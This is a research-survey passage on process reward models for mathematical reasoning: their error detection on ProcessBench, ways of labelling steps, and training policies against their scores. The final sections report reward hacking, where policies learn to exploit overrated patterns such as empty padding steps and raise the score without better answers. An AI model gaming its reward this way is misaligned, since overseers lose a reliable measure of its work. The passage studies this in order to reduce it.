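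Right answers with wrong steps behind them become more common as problems get harder. The Qwen team sampled solutions from its own 7-billion-parameter policy and had people check some of the ones with right answers. The share with a wrong step rose from GSM8K to Omni-MATH, as it had in ProcessBench. The scoring rule doesn't explain the rollout PRM's lead, because the team multiplied step scores, which suits labels from people or a judge better than rollout labels.

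The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) treats detecting wrong steps and distinguishing right answers from wrong ones as separate properties, and recommends that researchers report both.

### How many of these errors the models found

ProcessBench includes 521 solutions with a right answer but a wrong step. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each PRM identified the error. The open models from other developers averaged between 9.7% and 27.8%. The Qwen team's PRM trained on human labels averaged 38.2%, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd data averaged 3.8%. Only the team's two final models, trained on filtered labels, found more than half of the errors.

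Those averages give equal weight to the four parts of ProcessBench, although the GSM8K part contributes only seven of the 521 solutions. Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM, the best of the outside models, found four of those seven, and its average falls from 27.8% to 18.0% without the GSM8K part. The table therefore averages only the other three parts. It also gives the share of all first errors found and the share of flawless solutions in which the PRM reported an error, both from the full ProcessBench results.

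| PRM | Source of labels | Errors found, all flawed solutions | Errors found, right answers only | False alarms on flawless solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRM800K data | People | 37.8% | 36.6% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Math-Shepherd data | Rollouts | 10.1% | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| Math-Shepherd, as released | Rollouts | 15.7% | 13.7% | 24.6% |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | Rollouts | 14.1% | 12.9% | 39.0% |
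| RLHFlow-Mistral-8B | Rollouts | 13.2% | 10.4% | 46.5% |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Whole solutions | 28.4% | 22.2% | 76.0% |

The first two rows share a base model. When trained on human labels, the PRM found errors behind right answers almost as often as errors in general. Its detection rate with Math-Shepherd's labels halved when the final answer was right, which suggests that wrong answers were helping it find errors.

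The other rollout-trained PRMs lost only 1 to 3 points, but they raised so many false alarms that some of their correct detections must be luck. EurusPRM-Stage2 has the highest detection rate among the outside models in the table, but it also reported an error in three quarters of the flawless solutions.

### When the last step decides

Four of the PRMs that the Qwen team examined gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions: the Math-Shepherd PRM, Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM and both versions of EurusPRM. The lowest score has the most influence on which solution is chosen, whether a developer multiplies the step scores or takes the minimum. If that score belongs to the step that states the answer, the PRM is functioning as an ORM.

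An accurate value model would also give its lowest score to a final step that states a wrong answer. The policy got roughly a third of the answers wrong across the test sets, so this alone could put the lowest score on the last step in up to about a third of solutions. When the answer is right, such a model would give the last step a score of 1, so the lowest score should fall on an earlier step. The team reports only the total share of solutions whose last step scored lowest, without separating right answers from wrong ones, so we can't tell how much of that share wrong answers explain.

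Outcome scoring is expected from the two EurusPRM models, because their step scores come from a model trained on whole-solution labels. A true ORM can also judge steps better than some PRMs. When the Qwen team gave a 72-billion-parameter ORM one partial solution at a time, it averaged an F1 of 38.9 on ProcessBench. The released Math-Shepherd PRM reached 31.5 and the two RLHFlow models reached 28.4 and 26.6, but the ORM was about ten times their size.

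### Removing the words or the question

Another way to find out what a reward model responds to is to remove part of its input, as *What Are Step-Level Reward Models Rewarding?* did for models trained on preferences from tree search. Each step has two parts. One copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes a thought, a plain-language instruction without any calculation, and a second copy writes the equation that carries it out. The researchers trained reward models on different parts of these steps and used each model to choose the best of five candidates at every step of a new solution. They repeated this with two base models.

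| What the reward model received | GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math-7B | MATH, DeepSeek-Math-7B | GSM8K, Qwen2-7B | MATH, Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No reward model) | 78.5% | 31.2% | 78.5% | 31.2% |
| All thoughts and equations | 86.2% | 38.6% | 82.9% | 35.6% |
| Equations only | 85.8% | 39.6% | 83.8% | 35.1% |
| Newest equation only | 82.1% | 37.5% | 81.7% | 33.1% |
| Everything except the newest equation | 79.4% | 31.0% | 81.7% | 31.4% |

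Removing the thoughts made no significant difference in any of the four comparisons, with p-values from 0.44 to 0.89 over 20 runs. The newest equation alone gave 43% to 85% of the full model's gain.

This result is a bad sign for detecting wrong steps behind right answers, because the error can be in the words while the equation is correct. In sibling D, the equation 40 × 0.25 = 10 is true, and a careful solver would also start working out the discount this way, but the text wrongly calls $10 the new price. In the mask problem, the equation 6 × 2 = 12 is correct, but the text makes a false claim about two days in a day. If a reward model picks answers equally well without the words, its training does little to teach it to check them. But the experiment counted only final answers, so it can't rule out that the full-text models detected some verbal errors.

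The paper also concludes that these models have difficulty judging logic in natural language, because the version without the newest equation helped so little. That version may just have lacked information, though. It scored each step without the calculation, and two steps with the same thought can have very different values if one contains an arithmetic slip.

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how well released Skywork and RLHFlow reward models rank solutions when the question is removed. They ranked solutions by the last step's score. The table gives average accuracy over four mathematics datasets for two of their pairings. In the first, an RLHFlow PRM chose among eight solutions from a small Llama model. In the second, Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM chose among 16 solutions from a much stronger Qwen model.

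| Input to the PRM | Llama-3.2-1B solutions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B solutions |
|---|---|---|
| (Single attempt, no PRM) | 24.8% | 64.4% |
| Question and full solution | 33.0% | 67.4% |
| Question removed | 31.1% | 67.2% |
| First half of the steps removed | 30.8% | 66.4% |
| Second half of the steps removed | 29.7% | 64.5% |
| Question swapped for another | 23.2% | 64.7% |

Without the question, the RLHFlow PRM kept about three quarters of its gain over a single attempt, and the Skywork PRM kept nearly all of its smaller gain. With the wrong question, the gains almost disappeared, and the RLHFlow PRM did worse than no selection. Altering the numbers in the question also changed the scores a lot, especially on GSM8K.

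Xu and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that reward models assess whether a solution is coherent and depend little on understanding the problem. The effect of a mismatched question shows that the PRMs compare the question with the solution when both are present. A solution also tends to repeat the facts it uses, so a reader who sees 40 × 0.75 = 30 can guess most of the shirt problem.

The results do identify a kind of error that answer selection does little to train a PRM to catch. Sibling B computes 40 − 25 = 15, and a solution that continues with 15 × 1.10 = 16.50 is coherent. The error is visible only when the step is checked against the question, which gives the discount as 25%, not $25. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether their PRMs catch such steps.

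### Scores in 2026

The detection figures above come from early 2025, and models have improved greatly since then.

| Model | Year of result | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM, as released | 2024 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on PRM800K | 2025 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, no PRM training | 2026 | 74.3 |
| GPRM-14B | 2026 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on PRM800K | 2026 | 83.0 |
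| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2026 | 84.9 |
| TIPS, 4 billion parameters | 2026 | 85.2 |
| o1-mini | 2024 | 87.9 |

Most of the 2026 figures come from *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), which gave commercial and open models the same instructions. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored within half a point of Sonnet 5. GPRM-14B, from *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), judges each step after reading the whole solution, including later steps, and its own verdicts on earlier ones. TIPS is the method from *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*.

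OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, still has the highest score in the table, so ProcessBench probably no longer separates the strongest models well. Harder tests separate them better. The Qwen3-4B verifier trained on PRM800K was within two points of the Claude models on ProcessBench, but on Hard2Verify, which uses proofs that are difficult to check, it scored 63.1% while the commercial models scored between 81.0% and 86.0%.

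PRMBench tests models on particular kinds of step error and averages two F1 scores, one for wrong steps and one for correct steps. GPRM-14B scores 74.6, compared with 68.8 for o1-mini and 47.0 for the released Math-Shepherd PRM. GPRM has an advantage because its training included hard examples from PRM800K, the dataset PRMBench is built from. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes models trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench results for that reason. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues counted only how often a model located the first error on PRMBench, and all four commercial models scored between 47% and 49%.

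These results don't count errors behind right answers separately, but the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench is enough to set a minimum for how many a model found. It has 759 flawed solutions, of which 500 end in a wrong answer and 259 in a right one. A model that missed every error behind a right answer could find at most 66% of the total. GPRM-14B found 72.5%, or about 550, so at least 50 of them, or 19% of the 259, were behind right answers. The true figure is probably much higher. The Qwen team's PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data found 1.2%.

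### Labels, models and data

The clearest evidence on labels comes from two PRMs that the Qwen team trained on the same 860,000 solutions, one with rollout labels and one with labels from a judge model. The judge's labels raised F1 by 20 points on OlympiadBench and 16 on Omni-MATH, but lowered it by 13 on GSM8K. The choice of label therefore matters most on hard problems, where solutions with right answers most often contain wrong steps. Some of the gain may come from the judge's size, since a 72-billion-parameter model checked every step, while some of the rollouts came from smaller models. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) also got higher F1 on every part of ProcessBench by replacing rollout labels with another automatic label, which favours steps that move a model towards the known answer. Because this label is also derived from the answer, the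 result suggests that rollout counts are not the best answer-derived labels available.

The choice of training data matters too. With the same base model, the Qwen team's rollout data gave an average F1 of 40.1, and Math-Shepherd's gave 28.9. The Qwen set is about twice as large, and stronger models wrote and completed its solutions, so it isn't clear which difference raised the score. Size can't be the main factor, because PRM800K was the smallest of the four sets and gave the best result.

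Better base models have helped a lot, but perhaps only when the labels measured correctness. PRMs trained on PRM800K reached an F1 of 38.4 with Llemma-7B, 56.5 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 83.0 with Qwen3-4B. With Math-Shepherd's labels, F1 was slightly lower with Qwen2.5-Math-7B (28.9) than with the older released model (31.5). The training methods differed, so this is only suggestive, but it is consistent with stronger models learning biased labels more faithfully.

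The Qwen3-4B verifier that reached 83.0 also writes out its reasoning before it labels the steps, whereas the earlier PRMs produced a score directly. Qwen3-4B scored 74.3 before any PRM training, 18 points more than Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached after training on human labels. Most of the progress since 2025 therefore seems to come from models that can check a step by working through it.

Model size matters mainly among the smallest models. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The trained models scored 34.9 on ProcessBench with 0.6 billion parameters, 74.9 with 4 billion and 79.3 with 8 billion. Training changed the two larger models' ProcessBench scores by less than a point, but it raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on Hard2Verify from 37.1% to 72.8%. The researchers suspect that labelling conventions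 explain the difference, because their labels reject true steps that lack a justification, while ProcessBench often accepts them.

TIPS gives reason to doubt that outcome supervision is itself the problem. It rewards a reasoning model only for correctly predicting whether a whole solution is right, not for its step labels, yet the model reached 85.2 after training on 3,200 solutions. Gadetsky and colleagues trained a PRM without any step labels, and it beat a model judge by 8 to 14 points of F1 across the parts of ProcessBench. A plausible explanation is that TIPS lets the model use its existing ability to check steps, while rollout labels explicitly train it to rate some wrong steps as good. Testing this would require training a current reasoning model on rollout labels and counting the errors it finds behind right answers, which none of these studies did.

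Accurate labels don't fully prevent PRMs from rewarding wrong steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that PRMs of several designs, including ones that write out an analysis before scoring, often give high scores to plausible wrong steps. It attributes this partly to an imbalance in the training data. Even a wrong solution usually has several correct steps before its first error, so steps labeled correct outnumber steps labeled incorrect, including in PRM800K.

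Med-PRM-Reward, a released medical PRM, has the opposite fault: it flags too many correct steps as wrong. On *MedPRMBench* (2026), which scores models the same way as PRMBench, it detected 83.8% of the wrong steps, but its false alarms lowered its overall score to 56.1. GPT-5.4, which had no special training for the task, scored 75.4.

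## Checking labels against a second source

Sibling D states a false price of $10, but it gets a good label when the completer usually repairs the mistake. More rollouts can't correct that label. Correcting it requires evidence about the step itself, which developers have taken from models that read the step, programs that test it, and the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers.

### Keeping only the labels that two sources agree on

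In consensus filtering, Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team keep a solution only if the rollouts and the 72-billion-parameter judge place the first error at the same step.

If the judge flags the false $10, its label for D conflicts with the one from the rollouts, and the solution is dropped from the training data. The PRM is then trained neither to reward D nor to penalize it.

About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained after filtering. On ProcessBench, a PRM trained on them clearly beat one trained on all the rollout labels and did about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. Best-of-8 accuracy hardly differed among the three. This evidence suggests that the rollouts reduced the amount of training data needed but added little accuracy beyond the judge's labels, which would have taken less compute to produce alone.

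The released models were trained on data from a larger pool, with six to eight solutions to each of about 500,000 problems. The 7-billion-parameter PRM has an average F1 of 73.5, and it picks a right answer from eight attempts 67.6% of the time, compared with 66.2% for majority voting. An earlier PRM trained on unfiltered labels from the same procedure had an F1 of 40.2. Filtering probably doesn't explain the whole gain, since it added only about 6 points on the 860,000 solutions.

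The released PRM also does better than its own judge, whose F1 is 61.2. On Omni-MATH, it finds 55.2% of first errors, compared with the judge's 36.6%. This is possible because the PRM learns from cases where the rollouts supported the judge's label, and can apply what it learns to steps the judge would have missed.

### What the filter throws away

The filter removes hard problems more often than easy ones. Suppose a flawless solution has five intermediate steps, each with a value of 0.1. The chance that every step gets at least one successful rollout out of eight is

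$$\big(1 - 0.9^8\big)^5 \approx 0.06$$

Even if the judge correctly approves every step, the solution is kept only 6% of the time, compared with 98% when the values are 0.5. The PRM is therefore trained on few flawless solutions to the problems where a right answer is the least reliable sign of sound steps.

### When both sources make the same mistake

Requiring agreement improves the labels only to the extent that the two sources make errors on different steps. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 wrong steps, and rollouts label 40% of them good while a judge labels 30% good. If the errors are independent, both sources label 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the steps good and 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% bad. Keeping only the steps where the labels agree leaves 540, of which 120, or 22%, are falsely labeled good.

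Now suppose that half of the wrong steps are plausible and half are obvious. Rollouts approve 70% of the plausible ones and 10% of the obvious ones, while the judge approves 55% and 5%. The overall error rates are still 40% and 30%, but the errors now tend to fall on the same steps. In the extreme case, the rollouts also approve every wrong step that the judge approves.

| How the errors overlap | Both approve | Both reject | Steps kept | False good labels among those kept |
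|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, rollouts only | – | – | 1,000 | 40% |
| Independent errors | 120 | 420 | 540 | 22% |
| Both favour plausible steps | 195 | 495 | 690 | 28% |
| Complete overlap | 300 | 600 | 900 | 33% |

The sources agree more often as their errors overlap more, so a high rate of agreement isn't evidence of good labels.

For the plausible wrong steps alone, filtering makes the labels less accurate. It keeps the 38.5% of these steps that both sources approve and the 13.5% that both reject, so 74% of the remaining labels are false, compared with 70% before filtering. This happens whenever the judge approves more than half of a given kind of wrong step.

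ProcessBench gives a rough idea of how much the errors of rollouts and a judge overlap in practice. The Qwen judge finds 62.8% of first errors on GSM8K and 36.6% on Omni-MATH. The PRM trained on 860,000 rollout-labelled solutions finds 62.3% and 12.1%. Both do worse on Omni-MATH, although they may miss different steps. A developer could measure the overlap directly by counting how often rollouts and a judge mislabel the same human-annotated step.

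Rollouts can easily catch some judge errors. *GroundedPRM* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a solution adds nine quiz scores and gets 570 instead of 630. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, repeats the sum and approves it. Rollouts that used the 570 would all calculate the wrong mean, so the step would be labeled incorrect and the filter would remove the solution.

### Checking calculations with a tool

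GroundedPRM adds a mathematics engine to the search. It takes a problem with a known answer and grows a tree, sampling three candidate steps at each expansion. For each intermediate step, a language model writes a query to Wolfram Alpha, which performs calculations and solves equations, and compares the reply with the step. The result $v$ is 1 if the step passes and −1 if it fails. The final answer gets a similar mark, $F$. For step $i$ of a solution with $T$ steps, the combined score is

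$$Q_i = v_i + \frac{1}{T-1-i}\sum_{j=i+1}^{T-1} d_j v_j + \beta F$$

where $d_j$ and $\beta$ set the weights on later steps and the final answer. The sign of the score gives the label, and the PRM learns to write an explanation along with it.

A calculation check would not catch the wrong steps in the shirt problem, because the equations in siblings B, D and E are all true. The errors are in what the numbers stand for. D would pass the tool's check and also lead to the right answer in most rollouts, so combining the two sources wouldn't catch it. The language model that reads the tool's reply might mark the false price as an error, since it is also instructed to assess the step's logic. But a model's judgement carries the same risk of favouring plausible text.

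The formula can also give a good label to a step that failed its check. Suppose D gets −1, the next step corrects the price and passes, and the final answer is right. If all the weights are 1, D's total is −1 + 1 + 1 = 1, so it gets a good label. Zhang, Wu and colleagues drop examples whose explanation conflicts with the label, which may remove some of these cases.

GroundedPRM, trained on about 40,000 examples from MATH, reached an average F1 of 39.7. The released Math-Shepherd PRM reached 31.5 with about 445,000 examples, but it used a different base model. A second experiment compared GroundedPRM's labels with PRM800K's human labels, using the same base model and equal amounts of data. With 10,000 examples, GroundedPRM scored 35.0 and the model trained on human labels scored 25.9. With 40,000, the scores were 39.7 and 39.0, so human labels might well do better on a larger set.

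Training on the tool checks alone gave an F1 of 35.0, so they appear to supply most of the useful signal. Training on final answers alone gave 1.7. Other PRMs trained on rollouts usually score around 30, so the low score probably reflects a problem with this version and not with rollout labels in general.

The version without final answers approved a solution that factored 168 as 2³ × 7, leaving out a 3. A direct calculation would have exposed the mistake, since 2³ × 7 is 56. Even with an accurate tool, the labelling system may not run the right check, and the PRM may not learn to make it.

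### Labels from proof checkers

A proof checker tests whether a conclusion follows from stated premises, so it can assess a step's logic as well as its arithmetic. In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used two proof checkers, Z3 and Isabelle, to label steps. Language models wrote formal solutions to logic problems and formal proofs about grade-school word problems, and the checkers marked each step as correct or incorrect. This labelling needs neither a completer nor a known answer. The dataset has 40,000 steps, half of them wrong.

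One of their examples contains an error that rollouts would almost certainly miss. The premises are that $A$ implies $B$, that $B$ implies $C$, and that $A$ is true. The question is whether $C$ follows. A solution correctly derives $B$, then claims that $C$ follows from $B$ and "$A$ implies $B$", which is the wrong premise. To test this step, the checker looks for a case in which the cited premises are true and the conclusion is false:

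$$B \land (A \to B) \land \neg C$$

Such a case exists when $B$ is true and $C$ is false, so the step is invalid. But $C$ follows from the full set of premises. The solution's answer is right, and a completer would very probably reach it too.

Kamoi and colleagues tested whether PRMs trained on these formal steps could judge ordinary written mathematics. They measured AUROC, the probability that a correct step scores higher than a wrong one, on ProcessBench. Training raised it from 75.9% to 85.8% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 67.4% to 77.3% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Training helped less when the models were used to choose among seven solutions, adding 1.4 and 1.7 points on average across four mathematics tests. These results compare each model with itself before training, so they don't show how the labels compare with rollout labels.

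Proof checkers take the premises as given, so they can miss errors in them. If the formal version of the shirt problem gave the discount as $25, the checker would accept sibling B. Proof checkers also work only on steps written in formal language, and Kamoi and colleagues kept to grade-school mathematics to make that translation simpler.

*Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) distinguishes whether a calculation is valid from whether it suits the problem. In one of its examples, a step that calculates momentum passes every symbolic check, although the problem requires kinetic energy. The system first removes steps that fail those checks, then uses a PRM to judge whether the remaining ones apply the right principle. To make training examples, GPT-5.2 chooses a plausible but wrong principle and a symbolic engine carries out the calculation correctly. The resulting steps resemble B and D, and their labels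 don't depend on rollouts. However, these steps may differ from the mistakes that models make on their own, a weakness that Kamoi and colleagues attribute to artificial errors generally.

### Measuring how a step changes the likely answer

An alternative that takes less compute than rollouts is to measure how much a step changes the probability that a model gives the known answer immediately. *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) tested an early version of this on MATH steps with human labels. The information gain was significantly lower for wrong steps than for correct ones. It was also negative for steps that people had marked neutral, so it reflects progress more than correctness, as the advantage does. Sibling F could therefore get a poor label because it is a restatement.

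*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* compares the known answer with plausible wrong ones. Its score, called CPMI, for a step $s_i$ in a solution to question $q$ is

$$r_i = \log\frac{p(a^* \mid q, s_i)}{p(a^* \mid q)} - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\frac{p(\tilde{a}_m \mid q, s_i)}{p(\tilde{a}_m \mid q)}$$

where $a^*$ is the known answer and $\tilde{a}_1, \dots, \tilde{a}_M$ are wrong answers, normally four. The first term is high if the step makes the right answer more likely, and the second subtracts the average change for the wrong answers. The method rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and uses them as soft labels.

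Suppose $11 is the only wrong answer in the comparison, and a model initially gives $33 a probability of 0.10 and $11 a probability of 0.02. After sibling A, the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.01, so the score is $\ln 4 - \ln 0.5 \approx 2.1$. After D, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.40, because adding 10% tax to the false price gives $11, and the score is $\ln 0.5 - \ln 20 \approx -3.7$. The model cannot write out a correction, so this method can catch an error that a completer would usually repair.

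It can't catch errors that leave the answer unchanged. The wrong step in the mask problem would still get a good label, because the 12 it contains makes the correct answer more likely.

Every method in the table used the same 80,000 solutions, labelling model and PRM base model, so the comparison with rollouts is closely matched. The method in the second row adds a separate model's advantage to the value, as Setlur and colleagues did, and the method in the last row uses rollouts for the first step and CPMI for the rest.

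| Labels | ProcessBench F1 | Labelling time | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight rollouts per step | 27.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Value plus advantage | 36.6 | 117% | 238% |
| CPMI | 34.6 | 16% | 2% |
| CPMI, with rollouts for the first step | 36.8 | 30% | 18% |

CPMI labels beat ordinary rollout labels and take a small fraction of the compute to produce. The gain is uneven, and on the MATH part of ProcessBench CPMI raises F1 only slightly, from 38.8 with rollouts to 39.6. The labelling process excluded extremely difficult problems.

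The comparison with wrong answers is essential. A PRM trained only on the change in the right answer's probability had an AUROC of 41.9%, worse than guessing, while one trained on the full score had 76.5%. One possible reason is that any answer becomes more likely as a solution nears its end, whether or not the latest step is correct.

Royer, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Monte Carlo Net Information Gain*, extended this approach to tasks with many correct answers, such as writing code. They sample complete solutions to a problem and use a program to sort the answers into a correct set $C$ and a wrong set $W$. If $I_i(y)$ is the log-probability of answer $y$ after the first $i$ steps, then

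$$\mathrm{NetInfo}_i = \max_{y \in C} I_i(y) - \max_{y \in W} I_i(y)$$

A step gets a good label if this difference has risen by more than a threshold since the start of the solution.

Scoring answers instead of running rollouts saves the most tokens on long solutions. For a solution with ten 50-token steps, eight rollouts per step use about 18,000 tokens. Scoring eight ten-token answers before the first step and after every step uses 880, plus one pass over the question and solution. Royer and colleagues report that, across their data, their method used 110 million tokens, compared with 820 million for OmegaPRM and 4.8 billion for Math-Shepherd.

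Their 8-billion-parameter PRM scored an F1 of 73.2 on ProcessBench, and their 14-billion-parameter PRM scored 75.1. The rollout-trained PRMs they were compared with are older released models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. A simpler version that used only the reference answer reached 70.1. When choosing among complete solutions, the 8-billion-parameter PRM averaged 62.3% across seven tests, compared with 62.1% for an ORM from the same experiments.

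The method also ties its labels to final answers through its threshold. Royer and colleagues choose the threshold at which the product of a solution's step labels best predicts whether its answer is right. If a solution has a wrong step but a right answer, this criterion favours a threshold that labels the step correct.

### Labels without a known answer

Consensus filtering, GroundedPRM and both contrastive information methods need a known answer or a program that can check answers. Gadetsky and colleagues need only the written solutions. For each possible first error, they insert a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after the suspected error. They then measure how likely a language model considers those signs. If the suspected error is at step $j$, the score is

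$$S(j) = \log p^-_j + \sum_{t<j} \log p^+_t$$

where $p^+_t$ and $p^-_t$ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after step $t$. If the solution has no error, every step gets a plus.

Suppose a solution subtracts $25 and then correctly adds 10% tax to the resulting $15. The model gives the first step a 60% chance of a minus. If that step gets a plus, the second has a 10% chance of a minus. Placing the error at the first step scores $\ln 0.6 \approx -0.5$, placing it at the second scores $\ln(0.4 \times 0.1) \approx -3.2$, and finding no error scores $\ln(0.4 \times 0.9) \approx -1.0$. The error is therefore most likely at the first step.

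Gadetsky and colleagues score about 13 solutions together, so the signs on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. They then use reinforcement learning to train a PRM to choose error positions with high joint scores. The method needs no rollouts. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 4.25 hours for ordinary training on human labels.

Across the four parts of ProcessBench, the unsupervised PRM averaged an F1 of 48.4, while the same 14-billion-parameter model used directly as a judge averaged 37.2. A smaller mathematics model trained on the Qwen team's unfiltered rollout labels scored about 40. In best-of-8 tests on three datasets, the unsupervised PRM averaged 60.1%, essentially the same as the 60.0% for a PRM trained on human labels for the same solutions.

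A completer's ability to repair errors has no effect on these labels. But if the base model rates a false step as plausible, the PRM learns that mistake, and no answer or outside checker can correct it. *ScalePRM* (2025) makes labels by having a model verify each step several times and comparing the results. This gave an F1 of 67.5, compared with 66.4 for labels made with access to known answers. Repeated checking reduces occasional errors, but not errors the model usually makes. If a model approves D 80% of the time, a majority of nine independent checks will approve it 98% of the time.

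Gadetsky and colleagues also found that useless labels could get a high joint score. The score favoured marking the first step wrong in every solution, or finding no errors in any, because each repetition of a pattern made the next look more likely. They had to add a penalty that applies when roughly three quarters of a batch falls into these patterns.

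## What happens when a model is trained or searched against the scores

Useless output can also score well when developers use a trained PRM to guide a search or train a policy. A scoring error that hardly matters on ordinary solutions can become a serious problem when a policy learns to write whatever scores highest.

### The gains from Math-Shepherd's training

The early results were good. For *Math-Shepherd*, Wang and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. Their PRM gave a reward after every step, instead of the single reward an ORM gives at the end of a solution. They also tried rejection sampling, drawing eight solutions per problem and training the policy to imitate those with correct answers.

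| Training method | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MATH | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 66.6% | 19.2% | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Rejection sampling | 68.5% | 19.9% | 79.0% | 29.9% |
| PPO with an ORM | 70.8% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| PPO with the Math-Shepherd PRM | 73.2% | 21.6% | 84.1% | 33.0% |

The PRM beats the ORM in every column, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. Wang and colleagues then used a PRM to choose among solutions from the trained Mistral model, which raised accuracy further, to 89.1% on GSM8K and 43.5% on MATH. Setlur and colleagues later got larger gains over outcome reward by using advantages.

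The training set-up may have protected the Math-Shepherd policies from the failures that came later. Wang and colleagues capped sequences at 512 tokens, which left little room for padding, and used very low learning rates, so the policies changed slowly. Their table also leaves out PPO rewarded by checking the answer directly, which is the baseline a PRM has to beat when the answers are known.

### Why selection magnifies scoring errors

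A solution can get the highest score in a group because it is good or because the PRM overrates it. The larger the group, the more likely it is to contain a badly overrated solution.

Suppose 1% of a policy's solutions are wrong but contain some pattern that the PRM scores above everything else. This lowers the PRM's accuracy on randomly chosen solutions by at most one percentage point. But best-of-N selects one of these wrong solutions whenever the N samples include one, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^N$. That is 8% for N = 8, 47% for N = 64 and 92% for N = 256.

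A search that scores partial solutions selects the highest-scoring candidates at every step, so it has many chances to select a wrong step that the PRM overrates. If 1% of candidate steps contain an overrated error, a beam search that samples eight candidates at each of ten steps has a 55% chance of sampling at least one. Real PRMs have shown milder forms of the problem. Li and Li's cross-entropy PRM, for example, picked fewer right answers when choosing among 128 Llama solutions than when choosing among eight.

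Search leaves the policy as it was, so it can only find patterns that the policy already produces. Training makes those patterns more common. Developers usually subtract a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the original policy $\pi_0$. The policy that gets the highest total is then

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $r(x)$ is the reward for solution $x$. If the overrated 1% of solutions get a reward of 1 and all the others get 0.5, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the overrated ones make up 60% of the new policy's output. With $\beta = 0.05$ they make up 99.6%.

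The same formula explains the gains. If the highest-scoring solutions are sound, training makes sound solutions common. The outcome therefore depends on which solutions score highest. Tests such as ProcessBench provide little evidence about this because their solutions come from models that were not optimised against the PRM. Raising a reward model's score without doing better at the task is called reward hacking. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work on reward models for whole answers, which found that larger reward models delay the resulting decline in task performance but don't prevent it.

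### Why DeepSeek-R1 used neither PRMs nor tree search

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the best-known decision against PRMs. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training a large reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with rewards from fixed rules. One reward checked the final answer, or ran the program if the task was coding. The other checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek used no neural reward model for reasoning tasks, either for outcomes or for steps.

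The paper gives three reasons against using neural reward models: they are open to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning, retraining them takes a lot of compute, and they complicate training. The first two are connected, since a developer who finds a policy exploiting a process reward model has to retrain the reward model or stop using it.

The first reason becomes more serious as training samples more solutions. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 updates on 512 solutions each, or about 5.3 million solutions in total. If a pattern that wrongly earns a high PRM score appeared once in every 100,000 solutions, it would appear about 50 times in that many samples, even if training didn't encourage it.

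DeepSeek used neural reward models for helpfulness and safety, where no rule can check the answer. It introduced their rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates in the final training stage, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

Training didn't involve tree search either. The policy wrote 16 complete solutions to each problem, and GRPO compared their rewards. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% this way, so a policy can learn long, self-correcting reasoning without step scores. DeepSeek's paper suggests that majority voting or Monte Carlo tree search could still complement the finished R1 model. Majority voting raised R1's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 79.8% to 86.7%.

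### Padding with empty steps

*DeepSeek-R1* describes reward hacking as an observation from training. A few months earlier, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, had measured the effect of training with a PRM built from rollout labels. They followed the Math-Shepherd recipe, with eight rollouts per step and hard labels, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with PPO. The policy was rewarded for right answers, and some versions added PRM or ORM scores.

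| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Before this training | 24.90% |
| Answer check | 30.58% |
| Answer check and ORM | 30.57% |
| Answer check and PRM | 11.16% |
| Answer check and PRM, with Clip | 30.30% |
| Answer check and PRM, with Delta | 30.68% |
| Answer check and PRM, with Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

Adding the ORM changed nothing, probably because it could only estimate what the answer check already gave exactly. Adding the PRM left the policy far worse than it was before training. The researchers reported the 11.16% from the first of five passes through the data because performance fell so badly later.

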